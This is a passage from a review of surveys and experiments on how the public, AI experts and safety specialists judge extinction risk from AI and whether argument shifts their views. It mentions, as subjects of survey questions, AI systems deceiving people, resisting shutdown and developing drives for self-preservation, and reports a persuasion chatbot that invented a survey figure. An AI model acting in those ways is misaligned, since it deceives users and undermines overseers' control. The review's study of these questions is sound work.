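For other harms, the gap can shrink or reverse. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of the public but only 25% of experts were highly concerned about job losses, while 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI. Experts were slightly more concerned than the public about inaccurate information (70% against 66%), and more of them expected AI to harm elections (61% against 50%).

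The mix of men and women among Pew's experts can't explain most of the gap in optimism between them and the public. Most of the experts were men, and men tend to be more optimistic about AI, but experts were about three times as likely to be optimistic as members of the public of the same sex. Among men, 63% of experts and 22% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. Among women, the figures were 36% and 12%.

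It is unclear whether the public gives higher or lower estimates of extinction risk from AI than AI researchers do. A US survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found a median estimate of about 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, although the most common answer was about 1%. In the 2022 tournament's companion survey, 912 college graduates gave a median of 2%. The AI researchers' estimate of 10% lies between these two medians.

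### Naming a risk and picking it from a list

Rethink Priorities also asked British adults to fill in three blank spaces with the things most likely to cause human extinction. About 9% mentioned AI. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked a similar open question, about 7% of US and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned it. But when YouGov showed British people a list of possible causes in 2023 and let them pick up to three, 17% chose AI or robots.

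AI's share nearly doubled when people chose from a list instead of filling in blank spaces. The effect of seeing AI on the list was probably larger than that, because people seem to have picked only about two items from the list, whereas most filled all three blanks. As a result, the shares of most causes fell.

| Cause | Named without prompting | Picked from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
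| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

If AI's share had fallen at the same rate as the other three, about 6% or 7% of people would have picked it from the list. In fact 17% did, which suggests that the prompt made people roughly two and a half times as likely to choose AI. This calculation is rough because different organisations ran the surveys a year apart. Nuclear war is also hard to compare, since many people wrote just "war" in the blank space.

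Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI until somebody mentions it, but then find the idea plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, which is less of a worry once a pollster has listed it.

Neither method measures how likely people think the danger is. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity would leave it out if they thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were all more dangerous. The public can therefore rarely mention AI and still rate the danger as highly probable when asked for an estimate.

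### What counts as a worried answer

An American who puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% might have chosen "moderate risk" in the September 2026 poll for Politico, joining the 63% who chose that answer or a stronger one. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarised this result as more than half of Americans believing AI could wipe out humanity. Less than two weeks later, the same person might have told Quinnipiac that they were "somewhat concerned" and joined the 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But they would probably not have been among the 27% of voters who called extinction likely in the spring.

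Even questions about likelihood can give very different results. In autumn 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov it was somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*. That is about twice the 27% recorded the following spring. The share is unlikely to have halved so quickly, so most of the difference probably comes from the wording, the answer options and the people sampled.

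"Concerned" is even more ambiguous. A parent can be very concerned about a disease they know is rare, because the loss would be terrible, while other people use the word only for things they expect to happen. Lohn thinks wording would also affect experts' answers, and that they would give a higher number if asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe than if asked how certain they are that one will occur.

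Some of Quinnipiac's respondents were also thinking of risks other than AI escaping human control. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears a dictator with AI weapons counts as concerned in this poll, even if they reject the argument about instrumental convergence.

Many people who call extinction likely don't seem to act on that belief. Jain, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% of voters in the spring poll listed AI among their two most important issues. The 27% who thought extinction likely were made up of 25% of all voters who didn't list AI and about 2% who did. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expect extinction listed AI, hardly more than the 6% among voters overall. Perhaps the rest think extinction is far off or that politicians can't prevent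 it. Many may also never have considered the question before the pollster asked.

### Deadlines and definitions

The forecasting panel's experts also estimated, for two scenarios, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity over a five-year period. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

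| Deadline | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Moving the deadline from 2030 to 2100 multiplies the experts' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 25 in the slow scenario and by 10 in the rapid one. A journalist using this survey could accurately report that experts put the risk at less than one in a thousand or at one in ten, depending on the deadline and scenario chosen.

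Differing definitions of "catastrophe" make estimates just as hard to compare. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices continue. The panel's estimates for the same year were much lower, at 0.08% and 1%, but its threshold was 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people. A catastrophic outcome in the 2026 study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the experts in the two studies may not disagree.

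Combining the panel's two sets of estimates into a single risk estimate requires knowing how likely each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked panellists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI's progress. Its first report mistakenly presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist who was certain that AI would land on the border between slow and moderate progress would predict an even split in the votes, and the report would record a 50% chance of each. After critics noticed the mistake, the institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

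### Surveys of safety specialists

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to people working on long-term AI risk there and at organisations such as OpenAI and DeepMind. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, first because humanity did too little technical safety research, and then because AI systems didn't do what their deployers intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. One respondent answered about 2% to both questions, and another more than 95%.

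The questions cover more than extinction, since a pleasant future that falls far short of a wonderful one might count. They are also less similar than they sound. One respondent answered 20% to the first and 90% to the second, explaining that safety research is necessary but many other things also have to go right.

Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one in his first question. Of the 19 respondents who fitted that description, 11 (58%) did. He wrote that this cast some doubt on his prediction. Herd expressed a similar belief, that almost everyone who works on the problem puts the chance of disaster far above 10%, but didn't tie disaster to a lack of research.

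The newer survey fits Herd's belief better, but not perfectly. The organisers of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in the field, asked attendees beforehand to estimate the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. About a quarter therefore gave 14% or less, not far above 10%.

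The summit question also didn't mention AI. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from events such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The forecasting panel gives some idea of how much this could matter, although its question was about mass death rather than disempowerment. The panel's median expert attributed about two thirds of the century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

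A critic of the summit survey described a kind of echo chamber in which the organisers choose guests partly for their outlook, give them memos by prominent members of the same circle, poll them, and announce the results as what leaders in AI safety think. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered before reading the memos, and that their views varied widely. This weakens the charge that the memos shaped the answers, but it doesn't address the choice of guests. The organisers themselves warned that their sample probably leans towards people who had already decided that the risks deserve dedicated work.

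### Whether worry rises with knowledge

Safety specialists' high estimates don't establish that study alone produces worry. Specialists study the subject most and give the highest estimates of a permanent disaster in the table, which seems to fit the idea that worry rises with knowledge. But they are partly defined by their concern, and people who study the arguments and dismiss them mostly end up in the other groups.

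Comparisons within the public avoid this problem, and some of them also find more concern among people who say they know more about AI. In a YouGov survey from late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. But respondents rated their own knowledge, and someone who reads a lot of alarming news about AI may well feel knowledgeable.

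The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tested Americans' knowledge of AI. Those with high scores were more likely than others to think the risks were good reasons not to develop expert-level or superhuman AI. However, the test covered whether AI systems can deceive people and whether they can act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who had followed the debate about AI risk would have had an advantage, so the test partly measured exposure to arguments for worrying about AI. A test on how engineers train neural networks might have produced a different pattern.

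In other comparisons, people with more knowledge or experience were about as worried as others, or less worried. Pew's experts know far more about AI than the public does, but were less likely to expect major harm. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 43% of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. The workers' figure was higher because more of them had an opinion. They were also more likely to be unconcerned (51%, compared with 45% of all adults), and among people with an opinion, the workers were slightly less concerned. AI researchers with decades of experience were also a little less worried than their colleagues.

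The difference between knowing about AI and knowing the arguments about its risks may explain much of this. Knowing how to build AI systems doesn't appear to make people more worried about catastrophe, but familiarity with the arguments is associated with more worry among AI researchers and probably among the public. Herd's claim is about people who think seriously about the risk, so calm engineers who have never done so don't refute it. Superforecasters are harder to reconcile with his claim, because those in the 2022 tournament spent time on the arguments and still gave extinction a very low probability.

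Changes over time offer another rough test, because the public has heard far more about AI since ChatGPT appeared. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, found that the share of local elected officials in the United States who expected AI's long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023. Few of them can have studied the arguments closely in that time, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so their worry evidently grew without much expertise.

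Worry hasn't risen steadily since then either. In 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. The figure was ten points lower by late 2024, despite another year and a half of AI news, and then rose during 2025. In September 2026, several resignations and public warnings from AI companies made extinction a leading news story. Yet Quinnipiac found 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Quinnipiac's release gives no earlier figure for its question about human survival, so fear of extinction may have risen that month while everyday worries stayed the same.

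## What minutes or hours of argument do to people's views

Before-and-after studies and experiments test more directly how arguments about AI risk affect people's views. Researchers and campaigners have run them on a lecture audience, AI experts and thousands of paid survey participants. The material ranged from five headlines to about an hour of talk. Members of the public usually became somewhat more worried. In the one experiment on AI experts, a short text made little difference, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

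### An hour at Harvard

About 180 people came to the Harvard event in March 2026, and Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 who took both polls. Among those 89, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one.

Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares treated everyone in a range as being at its midpoint. A listener who went from 59% to 61% therefore counts as rising 20 points, while one who went from 41% to 59% counts as not changing. The median's rise from 50% to 70% was the smallest the scale could show from that starting point.

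Another 40 people took only the first poll. If they had all taken the second and given the same answers, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The true average for the whole audience could be lower still if some of them left early because the talk was putting them off.

Listeners who had known less about the arguments moved more.

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Rose | Same | Fell | Average change |
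|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The one remaining listener, who had heard nothing about the arguments before, also gave a higher estimate afterwards. The fall among experts comes from two people and could easily be chance, though the trend across the whole table is much less likely to be. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models learn human values.

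The simplest explanation is that people who already knew the arguments had little left to learn from an introductory talk. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, which makes the comparison less reliable. After an hour with Soares, some listeners may have realized how little they had known. Those whom the talk surprised most would then have been the most likely to tick "a little".

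Familiarity did not predict people's estimates before the event, which is more puzzling. If hearing the case permanently adds about 12 points to a newcomer's estimate, people who had already heard a great deal should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. Perhaps the effect of a first hearing fades, or perhaps people who keep reading meet objections that lower their estimates. Selection could also explain it, because newcomers who choose to attend an evening talk on human extinction are probably more worried than most newcomers. By the end of the evening, the people who had known least gave the highest estimates, which is the opposite of what Herd's claim predicts.

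Without a comparison audience, it is also unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from pressure to give the answer Soares wanted. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Nobody asked the listeners again a week later. Kestin raised counterarguments, but no second speaker defended them. That Soares helped write the paper is a smaller worry, because the questions and arithmetic are simple and the paper reports the awkward result about experts.

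The share of listeners who were very or completely confident in their estimates also grew, from 17% to 28%, and people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that listeners were genuinely updating their beliefs. The evidence for that is weak, because skilled persuasion can also make people more confident.

The main limitation of this result is that much of the audience was already worried. Of those attending, 57% began with an estimate of 40% or higher, whereas AI Impacts found a median of 5% among AI researchers on a similar question. The event may have made worried people more worried, but we can't infer from it how an hour of argument affects someone who thinks the danger is negligible.

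### Field's experiment on AI experts

Field recruited a more sceptical group and gave them less to read. About 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, received the survey by email, and roughly 10% responded. Before reading anything, 43% of the respondents agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Each expert then spent under five minutes reading a randomly assigned text, either one of the three about risk or the *WIRED* article.

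Afterwards the experts were slightly less inclined to call the risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say that technical researchers should be concerned about them, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario got much the same response as the *WIRED* article. Field concludes that experts see future AI either as a tool that people control or as an agent that people may not be able to control, and that a short text rarely moves anyone between these two fairly stable outlooks.

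The experiment was too small to establish that prior beliefs decide the outcome, though its result would fit that view. Of the 111 experts who took part, only 87 got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If Field had compared only the final ratings, a difference smaller than a full point on the five-point scale would probably have gone undetected. Field's comparison of each person's ratings before and after is more sensitive, but it could still have missed a small effect.

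Some experts also criticized specific points in the texts. One objected to naive extrapolation from a graph, saying the same method applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Readers found Russell's text the most plausible of the four. If a poor argument doesn't change an expert's view, a good one still might. Five minutes is also much less time than Herd meant by thinking seriously.

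Field's correlations have had at least as much influence as the experiment. Only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that familiarity statistically accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

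Experts who knew the term "scalable oversight", the study of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, were less likely to agree that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI (15%, compared with 41% of the other experts). Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

The worry could equally have come first, since alarmed engineers have more reason to learn the terms. Safety researchers also know the terms and are worried, so including even a few of them creates a link between the two. Field's averages for this group are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the questions about risk. Their average rating for the statement that people can always turn AI off was 1.29 out of 5, so none of the seven can have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term "scalable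 oversight", leaving them out would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, and some of the gap would remain.

Knowing a technical term is a crude sign of whether someone has thought about a subject. About half of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. This is close to the idea of instrumental convergence, yet most of the sample didn't know that term. Some of those who agreed had evidently met the idea elsewhere or worked it out for themselves.

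### An hour's conversation with AI researchers

Field based the survey's nine statements on objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews with Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading machine learning conferences. In each 40-to-60-minute interview, Gates presented the arguments that AI might not do what its makers intend and might resist being shut off, then discussed what the researcher thought of them and why.

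This is much closer to thinking the arguments through than a lecture is, since researchers could raise their own objections and hear a reply. It also reached people who had not sought out the subject, because the invitation asked about researchers' perceptions of AI and didn't mention AI safety. But Gates says the very low response rate biased the sample towards friendly people.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Gates reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new in their work. Few other studies of AI risk arguments have followed people for so long. The replies came before the release of ChatGPT, so its release can't explain them. Even if the interview had no lasting effect on any of the 15 interviewed researchers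 missing from the follow-up, the share for the whole original group would be about 43%.

Gates, however, asked whether the interview had affected people's beliefs but not in which direction. This is a serious gap, because a researcher who came away thinking that the case for AI risk was weaker than its reputation could truthfully have answered yes. Nobody gave a risk estimate before or after the interview, and no comparison group talked to Gates about something else for an hour. Participants may also have been reluctant, out of politeness, to tell Gates that the conversation had made no difference.

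During the interviews, Gates asked 58 researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything, and 24 said they had. That share is probably too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their mind. But those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), so the later answers reflect more than a vague wish to please at the time of the email.

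Gates also tried to identify which researchers could be persuaded, but mostly failed. Neither a researcher's forecast for human-level AI nor their opinion of the arguments predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect. This is weak evidence against the idea, suggested by Hinton's and Bengio's histories, that arguments about AI risk mainly move people who already expect advanced AI soon. The only result in its favour was that researchers who thought such AI would never arrive were somewhat less likely to say they had changed their minds, though the link was weak.

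Researchers who had heard of AI safety before were slightly more sympathetic to the arguments, while newcomers were perhaps more likely to report a lasting effect, as at Harvard. Sympathetic researchers had higher average citation scores and tended to work at higher-ranked universities. Gates made many comparisons without correcting for how many there were, so some of these links may be chance. Still, the citation and university results make it harder to dismiss sympathetic researchers as weak ones.

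### Articles, videos and headlines

Studies of the public have been much shorter. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory gave 350 Americans one of seven articles or videos about the dangers of AI, with 50 people assigned to each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, and rated their concern from 0 to 10, both before and after reading or watching.

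| Article or video | Rise in average estimate (points) | Rise in average concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| *Time* article by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 |
| CNN interview with Russell | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC interview with Marcus | 9 | 1.3 |
| *The Economist* video | 8 | 1.5 |
| Fox News video on the White House's response | 8 | 0.7 |
| *Time* article by Otto Barten and Yampolskiy | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on Hinton | 4 | 0.9 |

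Every item raised both averages. The items' ranking means little, since one person in 50 going from 10% to 90% would add 1.6 points to the average. The Observatory found that the medians for several items moved much less than the averages, so a few large changes probably caused much of the rise in those averages. It also found that items from outlets people trusted tended to have more effect, though not consistently.

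The result was similar in an earlier round in December 2022, when the average estimate of 500 American and Dutch participants rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. If that were one person's estimate, the odds they gave to catastrophe would have risen by a factor of about 1.6, compared with about 1.3 for the hour at Harvard. Either increase would take a sceptic from 0.1% to less than 0.2%. The comparison is rough because an average doesn't show how much each person's estimate changed, but neither result suggests that short exposure changes a firm sceptic's view much.

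The participants also became more open to pausing work on more powerful AI. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share answering yes or maybe to a pause of at least six months rose from 61% before the articles and videos to 73% afterwards, though many of those answers were maybes.

The Observatory's participants knew little about AI risk. Only about 12% of the Americans in the April study named AI as a possible cause of extinction before they read or watched anything. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* suggests that far more people have since heard of the idea. If people new to the idea change their views most, the same articles would probably have less effect today.

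Measured effects are even larger when people judge how much their own views have changed. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four short readings each and asked whether it had affected their concern about catastrophic AI risks. They spent about three minutes on the whole survey, and 79% said they were more concerned. A story in which people gradually lose control of AI seemed to work best, although the differences between the readings could be due to chance.

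Wilson did not measure participants' concern beforehand, and 20 of them were friends and family. The answer options were also unbalanced, with three degrees of "more concerned" and only one "less concerned". In the death penalty experiments, too, people reported changes in their own views that direct measurements before and after did not show. The 79% figure probably reflects how people think a reading should have affected them more than its actual effect.

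None of these three studies had a group that saw nothing about AI risk. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) included such a group in its three experiments, which had a total of 10,800 American and British participants. Some saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias, headlines about AI's benefits, or no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ only in content.

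The headlines about existential threats raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the rise in the third experiment was 0.31, which was no longer statistically reliable once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests they had run. The effects are small, but random assignment makes it hard to attribute the first two to anything except the headlines. Field's experiment would probably not have detected an effect of this size.

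Part of the rise may reflect a general unease about AI. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, such as biased decisions by software, by 0.18 points. The third experiment found a rise of 0.12 points, though with weaker evidence. These ratings should not have risen if the headlines had only made people take extinction more seriously. The experiment also tested very little reasoning, because people can learn from a headline that experts fear extinction, but not the reasoning behind that fear.

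Hoes and Gilardi measured only immediate effects, as did the Observatory. Even a lasting rise in an estimate might not change what people do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who studied how to involve the public in AI policy, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They think messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, do more to raise concern.

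### Conversations with chatbots

A chatbot can answer each person's own objections, as Gates did, but for thousands of people at once. Experiments on other topics suggest that this can change firmly held beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) found that talking with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it by about 20%. The effect was still present two months later, and it appeared even in people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

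The same approach may work less well on AI risk. Conspiracy theories usually rest on claims about past events that a chatbot can check and rebut, whereas disagreements about AI are mostly about forecasts and causes. Informed people also disagree about the danger, so nobody can say in advance which way a well-informed conversation should shift someone's views.

In October 2025, an advocate launched a chatbot to persuade people that AI would kill everyone if companies built superintelligence with anything like today's methods. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes the project. "X-risk-pilling" is slang for converting people to worry about existential risk. Users could rate the conversation, with the top rating meaning it had completely changed their mind. The advocate was optimistic but conceded that users who leave ratings may not be typical. Some users had given zero because they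 already agreed.

One critic found that the chatbot had invented a survey figure and given links that didn't work. The advocate answered that the chatbot rarely discussed surveys and that the site carried a warning about false links. Another commenter asked whether a similar chatbot could persuade people of false beliefs, such as that vaccines are dangerous. The advocate thought the method depended on being right, but kept the chatbot's instructions private for fear that someone might alter them to argue for anything. If that could work, the chatbot's success at persuading people is weaker evidence for its conclusion.

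When the subject is AI, a chatbot is itself a piece of evidence, and a person might leave the conversation more worried simply because it argued so well. A fair test therefore needs a control group that talks to the same chatbot about something else. *Just the Facts* (2026), a follow-up to the conspiracy experiments, includes such a group, which discusses topics like whether cats are better than dogs. In another condition, participants learn beforehand that the chatbot will try to change their minds, which is roughly the position everybody at Harvard was in.

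Using a chatbot may do little to change people's wider views of AI. *First Interactions with Generative Chatbots Shape Local but Not Global Sentiments* describes an experiment in April 2023, when many people had barely used one. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with an early ChatGPT-style system, and the others did not. The conversation affected how people felt about things closely related to it more than how they felt about AI in general. Hinton and Bengio were also reacting to new systems, but they knew enough to see what the systems' abilities implied.

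### When people hear both sides

A campaigner's article or chatbot presents mainly one side, whereas a debate presents both. In June 2023, a large audience in Toronto heard a debate on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds.

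Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports that the sceptics won, with an official swing of three points against the motion, though an early account put it at six. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Nobody has said how many people replied, and either figure could easily reflect who answered the email rather than who changed their mind.

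Munk Debates (2023) also stated that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but a three-point swing doesn't show that. The swing would have been the same if 20% of the audience had moved towards the sceptics and 17% had moved the other way. Measuring how many people change their minds requires tracking individuals, as Kestin and Soares did. The result is still a useful contrast with Harvard. When speakers of similar standing opposed the case for worry, there was no sign that hearing that case for an evening made the audience more worried.

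Debates reward quick answers, and the speakers are trying to win. Deliberative polls are designed to avoid this. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced reading, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on AI regulation with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and compared them with control groups. The participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*.

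Earlier deliberative polls on AI have tended to leave participants more optimistic about it, so careful thought about AI in general does not reliably produce alarm. This doesn't conflict with the other studies, because people discussing how a chatbot should choose its sources may never consider whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off. In two large online deliberative polls that together covered 32 countries, who agreed with whom changed more among participants than among people who only answered surveys, so discussion can do more than shift everyone's views in the same direction.

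*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested whether a short conversation with a chatbot could substitute for a deliberative poll. The study took 65 proposals from four earlier polls, about half of them on how AI chatbots should behave and the rest on subjects such as voting, energy and tax. It randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either some of the proposals or travel with one of six leading chatbots. The chatbots had no instructions to persuade anyone.

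The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and 44% of participants said their views had changed. Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern, so the most likely cause is the discussion of the proposals rather than contact with a chatbot.

In the original polls on American politics, people's opinions moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. After the chatbot conversations, opinions were slightly further apart, though the increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Perhaps meeting people who disagree affects opinions in a way that private conversation doesn't. If so, ten hours discussing AI risk alone with a chatbot could change someone's views quite differently from ten hours in a mixed group.

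Nobody appears to have run a deliberative poll on whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to spend several hours on either both sides of that argument or something else. So the claim that careful thought changes people's views remains untested for the amount of thought its defenders usually have in mind.

Introductory courses on AI safety offer at least that many hours, and their organisers could easily collect risk estimates on the first and last days. Those estimates alone would be hard to interpret, because worried people are more likely to apply and unconvinced students are more likely to quit. If a course had more applicants than places, its organisers could avoid both problems by allocating places by lottery and surveying everyone who applied, including those who missed out and those who quit. No published evaluation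 of such a course appears to have done this.

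## What weeks or months of debate do to people's views

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice held long debates between people who disagree about AI risk. In 2022 it ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity, and in 2023 it gave 22 people eight weeks of reading, video calls and written debate about AI alone. The two sides stayed far apart both times.

### Four months in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning.

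Most forecasting tournaments reward accuracy, but no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because the stakes are extreme and feedback is slow. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament therefore gave most of the prizes for things they could check sooner: persuading others, correctly forecasting intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and guessing what other participants would answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted explanations that would make other people's forecasts more accurate.

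The superforecasters' final median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio was nearly as large for extinction from nuclear war, where the nuclear experts' median was 0.55% and the superforecasters' was 0.074%. So something besides the arguments about AI may make specialists in a danger more worried than generalists. One obvious possibility is that people who already worry about a danger are more likely to specialize in it.

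Different expectations about AI's progress explain only part of the gap. The two groups gave similar forecasts for how AI would score on three standard tests by 2030. After the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, and their median estimate for the chance of extinction rose only from 0.38% to 1%. Most of them evidently didn't think that building AGI would be enough to put humanity in great danger.

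Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody could soon embarrass them with the right answer. As support, they note that people who strongly believed in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

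The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence for this explanation. Someone who expects AI to stay fairly harmless until it becomes very capable would also give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and extreme ones for 2100. Overestimating how many people agree with you is better evidence of a blind spot, but it doesn't explain why the superforecasters didn't change their views either.

Participants have offered more ordinary explanations. By the time experts and superforecasters began exchanging arguments, they had been working for months and many were tired. They mostly wrote comments to one another instead of talking, and one participant couldn't remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may have been unusually committed to the subject.

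### The objection that nobody had thought hard enough

Scott Alexander, who then put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, examined the results on his blog Astral Codex Ten in July 2023. He accepted that the participants were capable and the incentives reasonable. But he suspected that many had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and wrote that a couple of months spent discussing it alongside a dozen other questions "isn't enough for even a smart person to wrap their brain around the topic".

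Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, gave an account that supports this. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of the tournament's 59 questions, but McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, and McCluskey found no way to get them to look more closely. McCluskey's main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of cause and effect, that person began to think the problem might be solvable.

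Other readers suspected the opposite, that the experts spent too much time with people who shared their outlook and too little with thoughtful sceptics. Both suspicions imply that more and better contact would bring the groups together.

Alexander also considered whether ChatGPT, released a month after the tournament ended, had made the results out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later confirmed that superforecasters had underestimated AI's progress. But most of them already expected AGI by 2100, so Alexander doubted that its earlier arrival would change their estimates much. The institute asked a few superforecasters again in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, and most kept their forecasts.

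Alexander lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25%, mainly because so many careful people disagreed. He thought the superforecasters' arguments themselves were poor.

### Eight weeks in 2023

The institute designed its follow-up partly to test Alexander's objection. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed restated each other's views and looked together for evidence that would change their minds.

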